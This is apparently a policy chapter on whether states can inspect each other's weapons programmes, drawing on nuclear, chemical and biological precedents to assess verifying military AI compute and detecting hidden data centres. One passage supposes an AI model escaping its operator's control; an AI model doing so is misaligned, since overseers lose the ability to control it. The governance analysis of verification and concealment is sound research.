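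## Whether states can inspect each other's programmes

Foreign inspectors would not have the conflict of interest that weakens a domestic regulator, because they do not answer to the government whose laboratories they inspect. But a defence ministry has more reason to keep out foreign inspectors than domestic ones, since anything they learn could reach a rival's army. Governments have argued over this problem since 1946, mainly in negotiations on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

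### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites in nearly every country that has promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build a bomb. Its procedure has four steps:

1. The government declares its nuclear sites and the material in them.
2. The operator of each site keeps accounts. It adds what arrived to the opening stock, subtracts what left, and compares the result with what it measures at the end of the period.
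3. Inspectors check the accounts. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers and take samples, and they leave seals and cameras behind to cover the time between visits.
4. If the agency can't explain a discrepancy, it tells its 35-country board, which can report the government to the UN Security Council.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If inspectors find only 511 kg, the missing 9 kg is more than what the agency calls a *significant quantity*, which is 8 kg for plutonium and is roughly the amount a country would need for its first bomb. A government could turn separated plutonium into a bomb within weeks, so the agency tries to detect a loss of that size within a month. It allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which a government would first have to enrich further.

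Accounting alone can't meet this goal at the largest plants. If a plant extracts 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used fuel and measures it with an error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. The agency therefore also relies on seals, cameras and frequent visits.

In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that North Korea had understated its plutonium work. North Korea had declared that it separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, but the agency's samples showed that it had done so several times. North Korea refused to let inspectors into two waste sites and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agency reported it to the Security Council. Detection did not stop North Korea from testing a bomb in 2006.

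Before 1991, inspectors in Iraq visited the sites that the government had declared, while its weapons scientists worked elsewhere, some of them in other buildings at a nuclear centre the inspectors were visiting. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look beyond declared nuclear material and take swabs for traces of secret work. More than 140 countries have accepted the protocol, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require.

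### Whom the inspectors spare

The treaty does not require inspections in the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Each has volunteered some sites, and the agency chooses a few to visit. President Johnson announced the American offer in 1967 and excluded activities "with direct national security significance". He wanted to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The United States has since listed more than 200 sites, but the agency has usually inspected only a handful. The agency has little reason to spend its budget checking whether the United States is diverting material to weapons, because the country already has thousands of warheads.

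Paragraph 14 of the standard agreement also lets countries without nuclear weapons withdraw material from inspection for a military purpose other than a bomb, such as fuelling a submarine. The government must tell the agency how much material it is withdrawing, promise not to make explosives with it, and return it to safeguards when it goes back to peaceful use. The agency can't veto the military project or demand its secrets. No country has yet used the paragraph, but Australia and Brazil have begun talks with the agency because both plan to operate nuclear submarines. Australia plans to buy American submarines, whose reactors each hold enough weapons-grade uranium for several bombs.

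Someone who wants to exempt military AI could cite this history, because governments accepted nuclear inspections only on terms that left out the strongest armed forces. An AI agency set up on the same terms would inspect data centres in Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, but not those of the Pentagon or the Chinese army.

But the treaty also shows that governments will let outsiders inspect their own work. States own many of the reactors, laboratories and enrichment plants that the agency visits. Even paragraph 14 is narrower than the exemptions in AI law. A navy that withdrew uranium under it would have to declare the amount, whereas the EU AI Act does not require a defence ministry to declare a purely military system to anyone. A similar clause for AI could let a ministry keep a cluster's purpose secret if it declared the number of chips.

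The unequal bargain was easier to defend for bombs than it would be for AI. Stopping a tenth country from getting the bomb reduced the danger even though five kept theirs. But if the main danger from AI is a model that escapes its operator's control, that model may well come first from one of the leading programmes, which such a bargain would exempt. The nuclear precedent is therefore a good argument for inspecting public research and civilian state data centres, but it gives little reason to expect the United States or China to open their military ones.

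### Attempts to reach military programmes

The United States first proposed international control of nuclear work when it was the only country with the bomb. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its representative at the United Nations, called for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work. Under the Baruch Plan, no member of the Security Council could have vetoed the punishment of a violator, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy the bombs first and refused to give up its veto. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

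Emery-Xu and colleagues note that many scholars and officials of the time preferred an international monopoly of this kind. A monopoly would have made inspection simpler, because any enrichment plant outside the authority's control would have been a violation, whatever its purpose. A single international project for frontier AI would have the same advantage, but governments would again have to agree on who gives up what first.

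Inspecting military sites became easier once Washington and Moscow both had large arsenals and agreed on what to count. Under the New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the hosts could cover so that only their number was visible. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

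Checking what is inside a warhead without learning how to build one is much harder. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on this in the Trilateral Initiative, which aimed to show that plutonium from surplus weapons would not be reused in new ones. Their solution was an *information barrier*. A detector measured the radiation from a closed container, and a computer compared the result with agreed limits. The inspectors saw only a green or red light, and green meant the container held at least an agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium.

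Both sides have to trust such a device. The owner may fear that it leaks secrets, and the inspectors may fear that the owner has rigged it to show a green light. One remedy is to make several identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. Engineers demonstrated prototypes and lawyers drafted a model agreement, but neither government brought such an agreement into force.

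South Africa had more reason to cooperate. It built six nuclear bombs in secret, dismantled them, joined the treaty in 1991 and disclosed the programme in 1993. Inspectors visited the former weapons sites and compared years of production records with the uranium that remained. They found no sign that South Africa had kept any back.

The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to a single inspectorate for companies and armies. Since 1997 an organisation in The Hague has inspected both military stockpiles and private chemical plants. The convention's 193 members, including the United States, Russia and China, may not keep chemical weapons. Inspectors have verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, the last of which the United States destroyed in 2023. A country may still make small amounts of nerve agent for defensive research, such as testing gas masks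 and antidotes, but it must declare the laboratory, admit inspectors and hold no more than a tonne of the most dangerous chemicals. An AI agreement could set similar rules for a ministry that trains a dangerous model to study defences.

Any member can also demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member's territory. It goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's council vote within 12 hours to stop it, but under Scher and colleagues' AI treaty, the United States or China alone could block a visit. The host of a challenge inspection may cover equipment, lock away papers and delay full entry for several days. No member has ever demanded one, even after Britain accused Russia of the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

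The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded its own weapons programme, hiding much of it in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and drugs. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989.

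Later talks on inspections for biological weapons collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls among the reasons. These disputes were harder to resolve because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon.

### What an inspector could count in a data centre

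Daley likens a large AI data centre to a missile silo, because it is big and stays in one place, and to a fermenter, because the same chips can serve a company's customers, a university or an intelligence agency. The table shows what inspectors could check and what a rival might learn from those checks. It draws on Daley and on *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

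| Check | What it would show | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | The most computing the site can do | How fast the country could expand a military project |
| Links between chips | How many could train one model together | The site's bottlenecks |
| Electricity use | When the chips were busy | The pace of a laboratory's experiments |
| Data passing between chips | Whether the work matches what the owner declared | How the laboratory trains its models |
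| Repeating part of a declared training run | Whether the declaration was true | The model, data and code, unless the method protects them |

Inspectors could keep accounts of computing power much as the nuclear agency does of plutonium. Suppose a defence ministry has 100,000 H100s running all year at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier:

- Work the chips could do: 100,000 × 3.96 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP
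- Work the ministry declares: 1.15 × 10²⁷ FLOP
- Work unaccounted for: 10²⁶ FLOP

The missing 8% is enough for a training run at the usual American threshold. If the inspectors' estimate could be wrong by 10%, the ministry could hide the run within that margin, just as the plutonium plant could hide ten bombs' worth of material. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need more accurate estimates of how efficiently chips work and how much power they should use. Ansari adds that no published study gives the false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

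Monthly visits would be too slow, because the ministry's 100,000 chips could finish the run in 29 days, and a site as powerful as Colossus 2 could do so in under three days. Monitoring would have to be continuous, because an alarm is of little use once the developer has finished the model and copied it.

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One uses security features inside the chips. Two would attach separate devices, one using taps on the data passing between chips and the other using sensors that measure things such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. Some of the attached devices could work with chips that a country already has, which would help if its army distrusts foreign chips. A neutral cluster, like the one Shavit suggested for repeating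 training runs, could then analyse the data and report only whether the site had complied.

Many of these devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined cheat. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that checking data centres could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort, but that detailed rules for AI in weapons would be much harder to check. An inspector examining a drone would need to know what its software will do in battle, and few air forces would show that to a rival.

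An agreement that only required each side to warn the other might be easier to reach. In Daley's example, the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it, but neither would have to stop its runs. This would reduce the risk of surprise, but it would appeal less to a government that expected a temporary lead to become permanent, since the warning would give its rival time to respond.

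Better monitoring may not make agreement easier. A government that fears spying will restrict what inspectors can see, which leaves the other side less certain that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement can then demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which most needed inspecting. Daley proposes that rivals test monitoring equipment together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for a later ban on all nuclear tests, but it took them two decades.

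### Where software differs from plutonium

Inspectors can account for plutonium because the same 8 kg can't be in two places. But a government can show them one copy of a model while its army retrains another, and deleting a model in front of witnesses doesn't prove that no other copies exist. Inspectors would therefore do better to monitor the chips during training, before there is a finished model to copy.

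Training also leaves less evidence than nuclear work does. Inspectors could work out from North Korea's nuclear samples what its scientists had done years before. But an inspector who first gets access to a military data centre in 2028 may never find out what the military trained there in 2027, unless a device recorded the work at the time.

Nuclear inspectors also have a stable threshold, since the agency has used 8 kg for decades, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a model of a given ability. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that even an accurate total of training FLOP would not be enough against a government developing AI in secret. Inspectors would also need some evidence of what the model can do, which is much closer to what an army wants to hide.

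### Finding a hidden data centre

All these checks depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are. Satellites can help. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, but this rests on one analysis, in which a program recognised every site in its sample above that size and missed four smaller ones. Cooling equipment explains much of the difference. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container.

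The hidden training run described earlier would need about 37 megawatts before cooling. In a single building, it would probably stand out unless the owner had disguised the site. If the run were split among five buildings, each would need only about 7 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a government trying to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might succeed.

Electricity records would narrow the list of sites that might house large AI clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the world has about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts. Inspectors would also have to rule out smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, which use a lot of power around the clock. A government could also power a cluster off the grid. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft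 carriers can produce. According to the same source, the amount of computing chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a site with the same computing power would need about 50 megawatts after two years and less than 10 after six.

A government might try to hide a data centre's heat by building it under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) finds that satellites would probably not detect the heat from a working site except in shallow, calm water. A cable from the shore could easily supply the 150 to 200 megawatts that the paper estimates 100,000 H100s and their equipment would need.

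Repairs would be the main difficulty in hiding a data centre on the seabed. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Engineers could not easily replace parts inside a sealed capsule underwater. Building the site would also attract attention, because perhaps only 20 to 30 ships worldwide can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would be more likely to build underground or disguise the site as a factory.

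Chip sales records can also help find a hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace most of the chips that still have no known owner. That would leave about a million unexplained, which is a very rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Smuggled chips are particularly hard to trace because the sales records may list them as being in Singapore. By the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), more than twenty times as many chips have been smuggled into China as the hidden run would need.

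Some researchers think a few missing chips would not matter much. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, Plan A, a proposal for a verified deal between the United States and China, states that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. It predicts that a secret project on smuggled chips would fall behind the open ones. But 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be 200,000, enough for almost seven hidden runs at once. A project of that size might lose a race for the best model and still produce one that helps its owner make a biological weapon.

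People may be the best source. Iranian exiles exposed the secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Pasechnik exposed the Soviet germ programme. Suppose 200 people work on a secret AI project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 20 people, it falls to 18%. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends legal protection for whistleblowers, but this would help little if the government enforcing the law were also their employer. A military laboratory can also choose staff for loyalty, and it will need fewer of them as AI does more of the research.

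### What governments have agreed on military AI

None of the main international statements on military AI provides for inspections. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI, by 159 votes to two, with Russia and North Korea against. The United States has since moved closer to Russia's position on autonomous weapons. In November 2025 both were among the five countries that voted against a resolution on these weapons in a UN committee, while 156 voted for it.

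A series of summits on responsible military AI has lost the support of the United States and China. Both endorsed the statement from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse the statement from the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, but neither the United States nor China did. The declaration's 20 voluntary principles included testing AI systems, keeping humans responsible for AI weapons, and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed.

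The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons could in principle lead to a treaty. They take place under a convention on conventional weapons whose 128 members decide by consensus, so a single government can block the rest. In November 2026 the members failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), but they will keep talking until 2028. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while Jurist (2026), in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, blames American opposition as well. CNA reports that the final agreement leaves open whether any future measures would be legally binding (2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

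Even a successful treaty on autonomous weapons would cover the military AI that is hardest to inspect. It might not cover the data centres where an army might train a frontier model, even though inspectors could at least count the chips there.

In November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not say how either side could check the other's compliance, and a breach would be very hard to detect because the evidence would be in the software of a nuclear command system. A promise to declare every data centre above 10 megawatts would be more modest, but each government could begin checking it with satellites it already has.
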